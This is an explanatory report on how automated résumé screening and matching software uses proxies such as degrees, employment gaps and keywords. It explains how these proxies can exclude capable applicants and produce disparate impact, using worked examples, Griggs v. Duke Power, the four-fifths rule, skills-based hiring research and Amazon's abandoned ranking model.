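# Proxy variables in automated candidate matching and the narrowing of what counts as a qualification

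## How matching software turns an applicant into a score

Employers that receive hundreds or thousands of applications for a job commonly use software to decide which ones a recruiter will see. An applicant tracking system is the database and workflow software an employer uses to receive, filter and process applications. A matching system, which may be part of the tracking system or a separate product that connects to it, compares applicants with a job and filters, scores or ranks them. It usually produces a match score, a number for one applicant and one job. The software relies on signals that are easy to read, such as a degree, a job title, an unbroken run of employment or similarity to current staff, rather than a direct measure of ability. Many of these signals also carry information about protected characteristics, the traits, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids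 employment discrimination. The software may therefore reject people who could do the work, and may reject more of them from some groups than from others.

Estimates of how many employers use such software depend heavily on how the survey words the question. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, by SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting in December 2025. That figure counts any recruiting use, including scheduling interviews and placing job adverts, and probably misses plain rule-based filters that respondents do not think of as AI. SHRM drew its sample from its own panel and did not weight the results. Among organisations with 5,000 or more employees, 60% used AI somewhere in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100, so the share of applicants who encounter it is likely higher than the share of employers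 who use it.

In an annual benchmark of employers reported in Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go*, 39% of the North American participants said they used AI for "screening, matching, and/or ranking" applications. Most participants in earlier years had said they did not screen with AI, and the figure jumped when the question became more specific. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a poll of 1,000 hiring managers in which 79% had AI somewhere in hiring but only 35% used it to screen or rank. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 90% of US employers for hiring algorithms that screen or rank, a category broad enough to include simple filters. A quarter to two-fifths seems a fair estimate of the share of US employers that screen with AI, though none of these samples is random.

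### From résumé to score

Joan Pruitt, an invented applicant, is 47 and wants to become payroll supervisor at a regional hospital. She worked for a trucking company from 2009 to 2020, first as a payroll clerk and then as lead clerk, and by the end she ran payroll for 900 drivers in fourteen states. She then spent 26 months caring for her mother while keeping a food bank's accounts as a volunteer. Since 2023 she has worked part-time in a school district's payroll office. She has a community-college certificate but no bachelor's degree. Few employers would use every step described below, and commercial products combine the steps in different orders.

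A résumé parser extracts the text from Joan's file and sorts it into fields: name, employer, job title, start date, end date, degree, skills. Her résumé has two columns, and a parser that reads straight across the page will mix their lines together. Even an accurate parse loses information. The database has a field for her job title but none for the 900 drivers in fourteen states that her résumé mentions, so a search of the fields identifies her only as a clerk. The parser puts the food bank under "other", a field that later steps may not use. The software calculates 14 years of experience and a 26-month gap from the dates, but it has no field for the line about her mother, so the explanation for the gap isn't passed to the next step.

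Many application forms also include knockout questions, which end an application on a single wrong answer. An applicant might need work authorisation, a degree and the right licence, and someone who narrowly misses one condition is rejected just like someone who fails them all. If the hospital makes a bachelor's degree one of its conditions, Joan is rejected despite her fourteen years of payroll work. Suppose instead that the hospital accepts equivalent experience, so her application continues.

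Keyword matching comes next. A recruiter, or software working from the job advert, draws up a list of terms, and in the simplest version the score is the share of those terms that appear in the résumé. Joan's résumé contains five of the eight terms on the list, so she scores 5/8, or 0.625. She misses "multi-state payroll" because she wrote that she ran pay for drivers in fourteen states, which means that knowing the employer's vocabulary has become part of the qualification. The method also ignores grammar and context, so an applicant who writes "no experience of multi-state payroll" gets the point that Joan does not.

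Embeddings repair some of this. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, that a model computes from a piece of text, and the model's training places texts with similar meanings near one another. The software computes one list for the résumé, r, and one for the advert, j, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (r · j) / (‖r‖ × ‖j‖)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so that lists pointing the same way score 1 and lists at right angles score 0. For example, with two numbers in each list instead of hundreds, r = (0.6, 0.8) and j = (1, 0) give a similarity of 0.6. Joan's phrase about the drivers now lies close to "multi-state payroll", which raises her score. But the software reduces her whole résumé to one list of numbers, so a recruiter cannot tell whether the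 similarity comes from her payroll work or her prose style. The score also gives an essential requirement in the advert no special weight over a passing remark, and an applicant who pastes the advert into the résumé will score very well.

Up to this point the software has compared Joan with an advert. A learned model compares her with records of other people. Each record becomes a row of features and a label, 1 for the outcome that the employer wants and 0 for the rest, and a training algorithm looks for weights that reproduce the labels as closely as possible. In logistic regression, a standard method, the model adds the weighted features into a total t and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

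p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose the weights are 0.1 for each year of experience and −0.9 for a gap of more than a year, with a constant of −0.7. Joan's total is 1.4 − 0.9 − 0.7 = −0.2, which gives p = 0.45. Without the gap, her total would be 0.7 and p would be 0.67, so the gap alone puts her below a cut-off of 0.5.

Bommasani and colleagues studied models from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. On the vendor's advice, they treated a score below 0.5 as "do not recommend", and on average 41.8% of applications fell below that line. This cut-off gives an applicant at 0.49 the same result as one at 0.02, though some of the vendor's clients asked for finer bands.

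A large language model can take in the full text of the résumé, the advert and an instruction, for instance to rate the fit from 0 to 100 and give reasons. It receives what Joan wrote about her drivers, her food bank and her mother, along with her name, the year she left college and any clubs she lists, which a parser with narrow fields might have left out. Most of the information is lost at the end, when the model reduces it all to a single score, say 71. The employer has set no explicit weights, and the written reasons are also generated text, so they may not describe how the model computed the score.

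### What the model learns to look for

A training algorithm finds whatever predicts the label, so the choice of label determines what the system treats as a qualification. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives a hypothetical example drawing on work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. In it, a company defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people live further from the city centre and lose more time to traffic and bad public transport. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer, this label puts them at a disadvantage before anyone has chosen the features, even if they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

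If the label is "was hired", the model learns to imitate earlier recruiters. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that had far more applicants than places in the 1980s and built a program to sort them, based on past admission files. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, as the selectors had before it. In Joan's case, if the hospital's recruiters used to pass over people with career gaps, the model gives a gap a negative weight, however well those people would have run a payroll.

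Pymetrics instead used likeness to current staff as its label. As Bommasani and colleagues describe, the positive examples for each client were at least 50 current employees in the role, and the negative examples were random profiles from the vendor's database. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. The negative examples were other people who had played the games, not people who had done the job badly. Such a model learns what distinguishes the staff from players in general, which may include the skill the job needs but may as easily include traits the staff share because the same managers picked them.

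"Stayed a year" seems better because it describes something that happened after hiring, but this also means the employer can observe it only for the people it hired. Researchers call this problem selective labels. If the hospital has never hired anyone with a two-year gap, its records can't show whether such people stay. The label also attributes every departure to the employee, even when the cause was a long commute, a bad manager or a change in childcare, and the model will give lower scores to applicants who resemble those who left.

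In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm bad labels do compared with other faults in the data. They took seven datasets, ranging from income records to photographs of skin conditions, and damaged the training data on purpose. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group, up to all of them, and in others they switched a share of that group's positive labels to negative. They then tested the models on undamaged data. Missing people mattered less than researchers generally suppose, and wrong labels combined with proxies could matter far more. None of the seven datasets consists of job applications, so the result applies to hiring only by analogy. It suggests that an employer who adds more women to the training records but keeps "was hired" as the label may be working on the smaller problem.

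Employers want to know whether people with higher scores do the job better. Predictive validity is the correlation between a selection measure and later job performance. A value of 0 means the score has no linear relation to performance, and 1 means a perfect positive linear relation. The values that researchers report for common selection methods are well below 1. High accuracy on the training label does not guarantee high validity. A model could reproduce past hiring decisions almost perfectly and still have a validity near 0 if those decisions had little to do with how people performed. Bommasani and colleagues had data on more than 4 million applications but did not measure the validity of the games.

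### Two kinds of proxy

Arguments about hiring software often confuse two meanings of "proxy". A proxy for ability is an observable signal, such as a degree, that an employer uses in place of the ability the job needs. Employers can judge it by how well it predicts performance. A proxy for a protected characteristic is a feature that carries information about a characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability without naming it. The test is how well the feature predicts that characteristic, and it can do so very well even if nobody chose it with that in mind.

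Joan's career gap is both. Some employers take a gap as a sign of rusty skills or unreliability. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US human-resources employees, reports that 51% said they used AI to flag "risky" candidates, such as people who change jobs often or have gaps in employment. The company sells résumé-writing tools and has an interest in worrying job-seekers, so the percentage deserves some suspicion, but the practice is familiar. Mothers leave paid work to care for children more often than fathers do, and illness and disability interrupt careers too, so a penalty on gaps will tend to fall harder on women and disabled people. It may do so even if gaps also predict slightly weaker performance in some jobs. That case is awkward because the employer has a real reason to use a feature that the excluded group can rightly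 complain about.

Leaving sex out of the data does not solve this, because the same information can be recovered from other features. This is called redundant encoding. Ceccon and colleagues note that a single feature, such as the name on a résumé, can be enough to reveal it, as can a combination of features, such as a person's browsing history. They conclude that "fairness through unawareness", the policy of removing the protected characteristic, is ineffective.

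Other features can stand in for an applicant's sex. Suppose half of the applicants are women, and 30% of the women and 10% of the men have an employment gap of more than a year. Three-quarters of the applicants with a gap are then women. Suppose also that 40% of the women and 10% of the men have held a part-time post, and that within each sex this is independent of having a gap. Among applicants with both features, women outnumber men by 0.3 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.1, or 12 to 1. Deleting the column for sex changes none of these proportions. If the employer also deletes the column for gaps, 80% of the applicants who have worked part-time are still women. A training algorithm can use these correlations without any concept of sex. If past recruiters favoured men, negative weights on part-time work and gaps will fit their decisions better than zero weights would.

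### Griggs v. Duke Power and the measurement of unequal effect

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a job requirement that was a proxy in both senses. The facts here come from the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw. Duke Power had 95 employees at its generating station in Draper, North Carolina, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four operating departments, which were all white. Since 1955 the company had required a high-school education for new employees in every department except Labor. When it dropped the racial restriction in 1965, it extended the diploma requirement to workers who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, took effect, it added two aptitude tests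 for new employees outside Labor. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

The Court of Appeals found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements and let them stand. It read the law as covering only disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of a protected characteristic. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, holding that a practice that is neutral in form, and even in intent, is unlawful if it excludes Black workers and the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance. The doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effect is called disparate impact.

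Unequal effect alone did not decide the case. An employer may defend such a requirement by showing its "manifest relationship to the employment in question". Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Duke Power failed to show that relationship. A company vice president testified that the requirements rested on a judgment that they would generally improve the quality of the workforce, and nobody had meaningfully studied whether they did. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to perform satisfactorily. Between July 1965 and November 1966, white employees without a diploma were promoted at nearly the same rate as white employees overall. This small sample from one plant suggests that the diploma, as a proxy for ability, had little predictive validity.

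Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the same question applies to a machine that scores résumés. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing adverse-impact requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI. On this reasoning, an employer that can show only that its model reproduces earlier hiring decisions would seem to be in about the same position as Duke Power's vice president.

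To measure unequal effect, regulators compare selection rates. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who pass divided by the number who applied, and

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It compares a group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, and federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate (EEOC, 2024). In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues report that the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, the highest rate of any racial group, and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which is above the threshold. However, those rates pool 1,746 positions and the guidelines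 apply to each job separately, so the pooled ratio doesn't show whether any particular model meets the threshold. In *Griggs*, if census rates are used in place of applicant data, the ratio for the diploma requirement was 12/34, or 0.35.

The 0.8 line is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still amount to adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass a screen. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.75, but the usual test for a difference between two proportions gives a z-value of about 1.5, below the 1.96 that statisticians conventionally require. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z rises to about 4.7. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group and leave age and disability to other laws. They may be rescinded.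 According to OPM, the federal personnel office, the Justice Department called them unlawful in June 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review.

Under the guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must ordinarily validate it. One accepted way is a study showing that the procedure predicts, or correlates significantly with, important elements of job performance, which is the legal version of predictive validity. Where two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with the smaller adverse impact. The EEOC text also includes a caution that evidence good enough to support a pass mark may be too weak to support a ranking. A recruiter who works down a list of match scores from the top treats 0.81 as better than 0.79, and a study showing that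 people above 0.5 outperform people below it does not support that distinction.

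## Degree and employment-gap filters in applicant tracking systems

Knockout rules reject many applications before software computes a match score. Common rules exclude applicants who lack a bachelor's degree or whose employment dates show a gap of more than six months.

The figures usually quoted about these filters come from *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 study by Fuller, Raman and colleagues at Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. Its two surveys, conducted in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, covered 2,275 executives at companies with at least 50 employees in January and February 2020, and 8,720 workers that May and June. About half of the workers were "hidden workers", people who have no job or fewer hours than they could work, and whom employers' hiring procedures tend to screen out. The rest had been in that position and had since found work. Accenture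 advises companies on hiring, so it has some interest in the conclusion that hiring needs an overhaul. It employed two of the four lead authors and supplied staff free of charge, and the first author, Harvard professor Joseph Fuller, was a paid member of one of its programmes.

### How common the filters are

In the employer survey, 63% of employers used a recruitment management system, software that works alongside the tracking system and can score applicants. The share ranged from 54% in Germany to 75% in the United States. Of the employers with such a system, 94% used it to filter or rank applicants for middle-skill jobs, which usually call for some training after high school but not a four-year degree, and 92% did so for high-skill jobs. Among those that used it to filter or rank, 48% filtered out middle-skill applicants with an employment gap of more than six months.

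About 28% of employers in the whole three-country sample had a gap filter (0.63 × 0.94 × 0.48). In an interview, Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage? ‘Hidden’ workforce*, Fuller said that half the companies in the United States have one, but only employers that already filtered or ranked with the software saw the survey question about gaps. The 28% is still a lot of employers, though it dates from early 2020 and may have changed since.

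The study's best-known figures are based on executives' opinions. Fuller and colleagues asked them whether their own system filtered out people who could do the job successfully but did not fit the exact criteria in the job description. For high-skill jobs 88% said yes, and for middle-skill jobs 94% did. Only employers with a recruitment management system answered, and "yes" covered "always", "often" and "sometimes". About a third of the yes answers for middle-skill jobs were "sometimes", which an executive could have chosen after losing one good applicant in a year. Nobody checked how the rejected applicants would have performed. The figures therefore show how many of these employers suspect their filters of making mistakes, but the rate of mistakes could be high or low. Still, the people responsible for these systems seem to have little faith in them. On middle-skill jobs they were more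 critical than workers, 87% of whom said yes.

### How a job description accumulates requirements

A filter screens for whatever the job description lists, and employers rarely write that description from scratch. For middle-skill jobs, 72% of employers in the survey reused the existing description or changed it slightly, and only 8% wrote a new one. For high-skill jobs, a quarter wrote a new one. Only about a third asked the hiring manager for input. At the hospital where Joan Pruitt wants to supervise payroll, a recruiter might add the new payroll package to the advert without removing the old one. After a few such updates, the advert would list every skill the hospital has wanted in the past fifteen years.

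Employers don't wait for a candidate who meets every listed requirement. Of the executives, 47% said that half or fewer of their middle-skill hires over the previous three years had met them all, and 21% said that all of their high-skill hires had. If employers regularly hire people who don't meet a requirement, it is a preference. A recruiter who reads the application can treat it as one, but a knockout rule rejects any applicant who doesn't meet it.

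The college degree is the most familiar example. Degree inflation is the practice of requiring a degree for jobs that people without one already do. The Center of the American Experiment's *Dropping unnecessary degree requirements is good for workers and the economy* cites an earlier Harvard study, which found that 67% of adverts for production supervisors in 2015 asked for a degree, while 16% of the people doing the job had one. Some of the increase has a reasonable explanation, since middle-skill jobs have changed and employers doubt that non-graduates have the social skills they want. But Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024), in *Skills-Based Hiring*, attribute much of it to the growing supply of graduates. The share of Americans with a college degree rose from 8% in 1960 to 38% in 2022, so employers could insist on graduates even where the tasks had stayed the same. They count payroll clerks,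 Joan's occupation, among the jobs that could most easily drop the requirement, but 22% of adverts for the job still had it.

### The arithmetic of several requirements

Suppose the hospital lists five requirements, and 80% of the people who could do the job meet each one. If meeting one requirement has no bearing on meeting another, the share who meet all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

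If a filter has five independent requirements and 80% of capable people meet each one, it rejects two-thirds of them, although each requirement looks lenient on its own. With ten such requirements, only 11% would remain. Real requirements overlap, because someone with a degree is also more likely to have, say, a professional certificate. Overlap softens the effect, and if the same 80% of people met all five requirements, 80% would pass. The filter can also reject more people than the calculation suggests. If a different fifth of the capable people missed each requirement, nobody would pass.

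Differences between groups also compound across requirements. Suppose all the applicants could do the job, and 80% of the men but 70% of the women meet each requirement. The impact ratio for any single requirement is 0.70/0.80, or 0.875, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But only 17% of the women and 33% of the men meet all five, a ratio of 0.51, well below the four-fifths threshold. An employer that checked each requirement separately would see no sign of adverse impact.

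Multiplication also explains why no strength can make up for a missed requirement. If each requirement an applicant meets scores 1 and each one she misses scores 0, a single 0 makes the product 0. Joan's fourteen years in payroll score 1 for "at least five years' experience", the same as five years would. A weighted score adds instead of multiplying, so a strength can offset a weakness. With the weights in Joan's earlier example, nine extra years of experience cancel a gap.

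Employers who compare whole applications seem to weigh strengths against weaknesses. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) describes a hiring experiment in which an AI skill on an application could compensate for conventional disadvantages in the labour market. The skill could not have helped applicants if a filter had already rejected them for those disadvantages.

### Negative and affirmative filters

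Fuller and colleagues recommend that employers replace negative filters with affirmative ones. A negative filter excludes applicants for something undesirable or missing, such as a criminal conviction, an employment gap or the lack of a degree. An affirmative filter searches for the skills and experience at the core of the job. One of their examples is a cumulative five years of technical sales and service. The hospital might search for applicants who have run a payroll for several hundred people, which would include Joan.

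Rewording a negative filter as an affirmative one doesn't by itself change who is rejected, because "must have a degree" and "reject if no degree" remove the same people. Similarly, a filter that requires more than four years of technical sales experience still rejects someone with four. The experience requirement is an improvement because it is closer to the work, and because it counts total experience over a career, so a break in the middle doesn't matter. An employer could also use it to rank applicants who meet it higher, without rejecting those who don't.

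Fuller and colleagues did not test whether affirmative filters produce better hires. They suggest using AI to identify which features of current employees' backgrounds correlate with success. That would bring back the problem of selective labels, because the old filters helped select those employees. The study's own list of technology pitfalls includes AI that predicts future success from past results.

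### Whom the filters remove

Fuller and colleagues say employment gaps can result from a difficult pregnancy, a spouse's illness, the applicant's own illness or a move to follow a partner in the armed forces. A six-month limit treats all of these like a loss of interest in working, and some people are more likely to experience them than others. In US government data that the study analyses, about nine in ten people who work part-time to look after children or other relatives are women. These data cover reduced hours rather than gaps, but they give a fair idea of who leaves work to care for someone. Applicants have since argued in court that a gap can also reveal a disability.

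Former prisoners face two filters, one for the conviction and one for the employment gap left by their time in prison. An employer that stops asking about convictions but keeps the gap filter will still reject many of them. This is an example of redundant encoding, even though the system has only two rules and no learned model.

Credential and keyword filters tend to screen out veterans and immigrants. A veteran may have done a job for years without the civilian certificate that the advert asks for. Fuller told the Harvard Gazette that an employer looking for a salesperson searches for sales experience, and veterans' descriptions of their work often lack such words. Immigrants may have qualifications that employers in their new country do not recognise. In the worker survey, qualifications and skills were the barrier most strongly associated with immigrants, as they were with people without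 degrees.

The degree filter affects the most people. According to Brookings' *States are leading the effort to remove degree requirements from government jobs*, over half of US workers gained their skills by routes other than a bachelor's degree, most commonly on the job. Hujber, writing for SSTI, a US innovation-policy organisation, notes that fewer Black and Hispanic people than white people earn degrees. A degree requirement therefore sorts applicants by race as well as by schooling, as the high-school diploma requirement did in *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

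### What happened when employers dropped the degree

Many large employers have announced that they will stop requiring degrees and hire for skills instead, a policy called skills-based hiring. Sigelman and colleagues, working for Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, checked whether this changed who got the jobs. They identified 11,332 roles, each an occupation at one large employer, that had lost a degree requirement in or after 2014. They used online career histories to compare the people hired into these roles before and after the change, and compared the results with similar roles elsewhere. The share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

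Only 3.6% of roles had dropped the degree requirement, so the 3.5-point increase in those roles amounts to 0.13 points across all roles. The study estimates about 97,000 extra hires out of 77 million in 2023, fewer than one in 700. That is a fair measure of how little the movement had changed American hiring, but a rather harsh measure of the policy itself, because the 77 million include hires into jobs that never asked for a degree. The 3.5-point increase is a better guide to what an employer can expect from removing the requirement from its adverts.

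Firms varied widely around this average. At 37% of them, including Walmart, Apple and General Motors, hiring of non-graduates into these roles rose by 18% on average and stayed up. At 45%, including Bank of America, Amazon and Oracle, it hardly changed. The remaining 18%, including Nike and Uber, made early gains and then lost them. Sigelman and colleagues say that the first group accounts for nearly all of the change. This is partly true by definition, because they grouped the firms by how their hiring changed, and some firms may be in the first group by chance.

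In roles that had dropped the degree requirement, 58% of non-graduates were still with the employer two years later, compared with 48% of graduates. This may mean that the non-graduates suited the work. They had also received an average pay rise of about 25%, and probably had fewer chances of matching that pay elsewhere.

Online career histories may miss people who do not keep a profile, but a study using US administrative data came to a similar conclusion. In *Are decredentialed jobs a route to upward mobility?*, Lyttelton, Nelson and Wilmers matched job adverts to hires and found that most employers that drop the degree requirement keep hiring graduates. The non-graduates hired into these jobs earn about $6,000 a year more than similar workers with similar earlier pay, and the advantage lasts at least five years. They are also more likely to be Black, Hispanic or female than the people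 already in those jobs, which suggests that the degree requirement had been keeping members of these groups out.

More recent research gives little sign of faster change. In *Credential Fluency*, Rao, Weathers and Martin (2026) studied more than 1,000 large US employers for the Burning Glass Institute and OneTen, an organisation that promotes hiring without degrees. After firms removed a degree requirement, the share of their hires with a non-degree credential, such as a cloud-computing certificate, rose by 2 points. This does not show a decline from the 3.5 points, because it is a different measure that also counts graduates who hold such credentials.

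The software is part of the explanation. Rao and colleagues found that most tracking systems lack fields for a certificate's issuer, identification number or expiry date, so recruiters can't reliably filter for certificates but still have a field for degrees. Managers' preferences also matter. *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US employers by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation. In the past three years, 23% had removed degree requirements from some roles, but 76% preferred applicants with a bachelor's degree even when the job did not require one. If a recruiter turns that preference into a ranking criterion, Joan passes the knockout question but ends up on page nine of the list.

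Job adverts no longer show a clear trend in degree requirements. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the share of US adverts requiring at least a college degree fell from 20.4% in 2019 to 17.8% in January 2024. Its later figures put the share at 16.6% in November 2023 and 19.3% in November 2025. Much of that rise came from a change in which jobs employers were advertising. With the mix of job titles held at its 2019 level, the twelve-month average rose only from 18.5% in March 2024 to 18.6% in November 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab interprets this as a real increase in requirements, but a rise of 0.1 percentage points is weak evidence of anything more than a halt in the decline. In contrast, LinkedIn data in Korn Ferry's *No Degree Necessary* show 30% of paid adverts omitting degree requirements, up from 19% in 2019. The two sites carry different jobs, and recruiters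 can still filter by degree when the advert doesn't mention one.

Governments have been more consistent, at least in their job adverts. *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* (Heck, Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that in US states that publicly committed to dropping degree requirements, the share of government adverts requiring a degree fell by 2.5 points for each additional year of the policy. The estimate covers adverts, not hires, so the gap between the two that Sigelman and colleagues found in large firms may also exist in state governments.

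Replacing the degree with certificates may also create another filter. Harris (2025) argues in *Credentialism at Work* that non-degree credentials have set off an arms race among workers, who must spend their own time and money on them, and that they perpetuate racial inequities. Figures from Rao and colleagues partly answer this. A year after earning a credential, Black workers had gained $2,116 in annual pay relative to similar workers without one, and white workers about $1,100. But Rao and colleagues also cite research finding that only about one in eight credentials meaningfully improves a worker's pay or career. An employer that filters on certificates without knowing which ones matter would be asking applicants to pay for a credential that costs less than a degree but may be a worse proxy.

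### The volume of applications

Employers can reasonably reply that they receive too many applications to read. Fuller and colleagues cite estimates that an average job advert drew almost 120 applicants in the early 2010s, and that by the end of the decade a corporation's advert drew about 250, of whom the company would typically interview four to six. Reading 250 applications for five minutes each would take nearly 21 hours. The National Governors Association's *Empowering Progress*, which favours skills-based hiring, acknowledges that assessing skills takes more time for both employers and candidates. A degree rule is quick, and it applies the same test to the last application of the day as to the first. Responding to the complaint that AI is biased, Fuller told the Harvard Gazette that the old system was biased too.

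Reading every cover letter may now be a poor use of a recruiter's time, because with generative AI a polished letter no longer shows that the applicant put effort into it. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) models a labour market in which written applications no longer convey information about ability. In the model, employers hire high-ability workers less often than before, and these workers cannot rely on their observable characteristics to set themselves apart. Relying on easily observed characteristics therefore does not recover the information that letters used to provide.

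An employer with many applications needs some way to shorten the list, but that does not make a degree or an unbroken career a good way to do it. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 250 applicants could do the job, and the five requirements leave 33 of them. That is plenty for six interviews, so the hospital fills the post. The recruiter, whom most companies judge on speed and cost, has done well, and no one at the hospital has any reason to think about the other 67 qualified applicants. Employers notice this loss mainly when applicants are scarce, and they began to question their degree requirements in the tight labour markets before and after the pandemic. Indeed Hiring Lab raises the possibility that some employers have recently added degree requirements to shorten their lists in a competitive market.

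Instead of filtering by degree, the hospital could screen only for requirements that the law or the work makes essential, then select 30 of the remaining applications at random and read those properly. This would take no longer than reading the 30 that a degree filter might leave, and the random selection itself would not favour any group. However, it would ignore anything useful that a degree indicates about an applicant. Whether the degree filter is better than random selection depends on how well degrees predict performance in the job. An employer that has only ever hired graduates cannot find this out from its own records, because they include no non-graduates for comparison.

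## Amazon's résumé-ranking model

Amazon's model, trained on ten years of résumés, is the best-known case of a matching system that marked women down. Nearly everything public about it comes from one Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on anonymous sources familiar with the project.

### What Reuters' sources said and what Amazon said

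In 2014 Amazon began building programs to review résumés. The team, based at its engineering office in Edinburgh, grew to about a dozen people and wanted software that could search the web for candidates worth recruiting. The software gave each candidate one to five stars. One source said the company hoped to put in 100 résumés, get back the best five and hire those people. The team created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from the résumés of past candidates, most of whom were men.

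By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not rating men and women alike for software development and other technical jobs. According to the sources, it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. One person said that it also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

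According to the report, the models learned to give little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as writing code. If nearly every applicant can program, that skill does not distinguish the people Amazon hired from the people it turned down, however much the job depends on it. A model trained on such a pool has to rely on whatever varies between programmers, including how they write, which helps explain the preference for certain verbs.

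Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but the sources said the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. By early 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team. Dastin's sources said that the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, that the results were almost random, and that executives had lost hope in the project. Later accounts tend to give only the bias against women as the reason. The number of terms may have contributed to the poor results. If none of the 50,000 terms were related to hiring, about 2,500 would still pass the usual 5% test for a statistical association by chance.

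It is unclear whether the scores affected anyone's chances. The sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. In an early version of the story, published by Arab News as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Amazon declined to comment on the tool and said it was committed to diversity and equality. The updated Reuters version adds Amazon's statement that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Amazon did not elaborate, and it did not deny that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

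Both accounts could be true if recruiters used the lists to find people and then judged them in other ways. But a woman near the bottom of a list might have been passed over before anyone evaluated her. Amazon has not published the models or their scores, so outsiders cannot estimate how many women this happened to, if any.

One source said that Amazon kept a "much-watered down version" of the model for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and another said that a new Edinburgh team would try again with a focus on diversity. ERE's *Why is Amazon encouraging recruiters to resign* (2022) reports that, according to a leaked memo, Amazon was going ahead with Automated Applicant Evaluation, a tool begun years earlier.

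### How a word acquires a penalty

A word can acquire a penalty even if the data have no column for sex. Suppose 800 men and 200 women of equal ability have applied for a job, and past recruiters hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women. A certain word appears on 40% of the women's résumés and 2% of the men's. The recruiters paid no attention to the word itself, so within each sex it makes no difference to who gets the job. On average, the records will look like this:

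| | Résumés with the word | Hired | Résumés without the word | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 4 | 120 | 6 |
| Men | 16 | 1.6 | 784 | 78.4 |
| Total | 96 | 5.6 | 904 | 84.4 |
| Hiring rate | | 5.8% | | 9.3% |

A model that has only the word to go on finds that résumés with it did worse. In a logistic regression, the weight on the word is the difference between the logarithms of the two odds of being hired:

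ln(5.6 / 90.4) − ln(84.4 / 819.6) = −0.51

This reduces an applicant's odds by about 40%. If the data included a column for sex, the model would give the word a weight of zero and being a woman a weight of −0.75. Deleting that column leaves the recruiters' preference in the hiring records, so the model shifts part of that weight to the word.

The word is a crude substitute for sex, since 120 of the women don't use it and 16 men are penalised for using it. The average predicted chance of being hired is 7.9% for women and 9.3% for men, a much smaller gap than the one the recruiters produced. But a ranking can greatly increase the effect of this small gap, because all 904 résumés without the word rank above all 96 with it. If a recruiter reads only those 904, they will see 98% of the men but only 60% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.61.

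If the recruiters had hired 10% of both sexes, the rate would be 10% with or without the word, and the penalty would disappear even though men still outnumbered women by four to one. In this example the harm comes from the recruiters' decisions, which fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that biased labels can matter more than people missing from the data.

Amazon's case may have been different. Dastin emphasises that most of the résumés came from men, but does not say what outcome the team trained the models to predict. If the models scored résumés by their resemblance to past ones, the number of women would also affect the scores. In the example, the word appears on 9.6% of all résumés, but it would appear on 21% if there were 500 men and 500 women. A model that favoured typical wording would therefore penalise the word partly because few women had applied.

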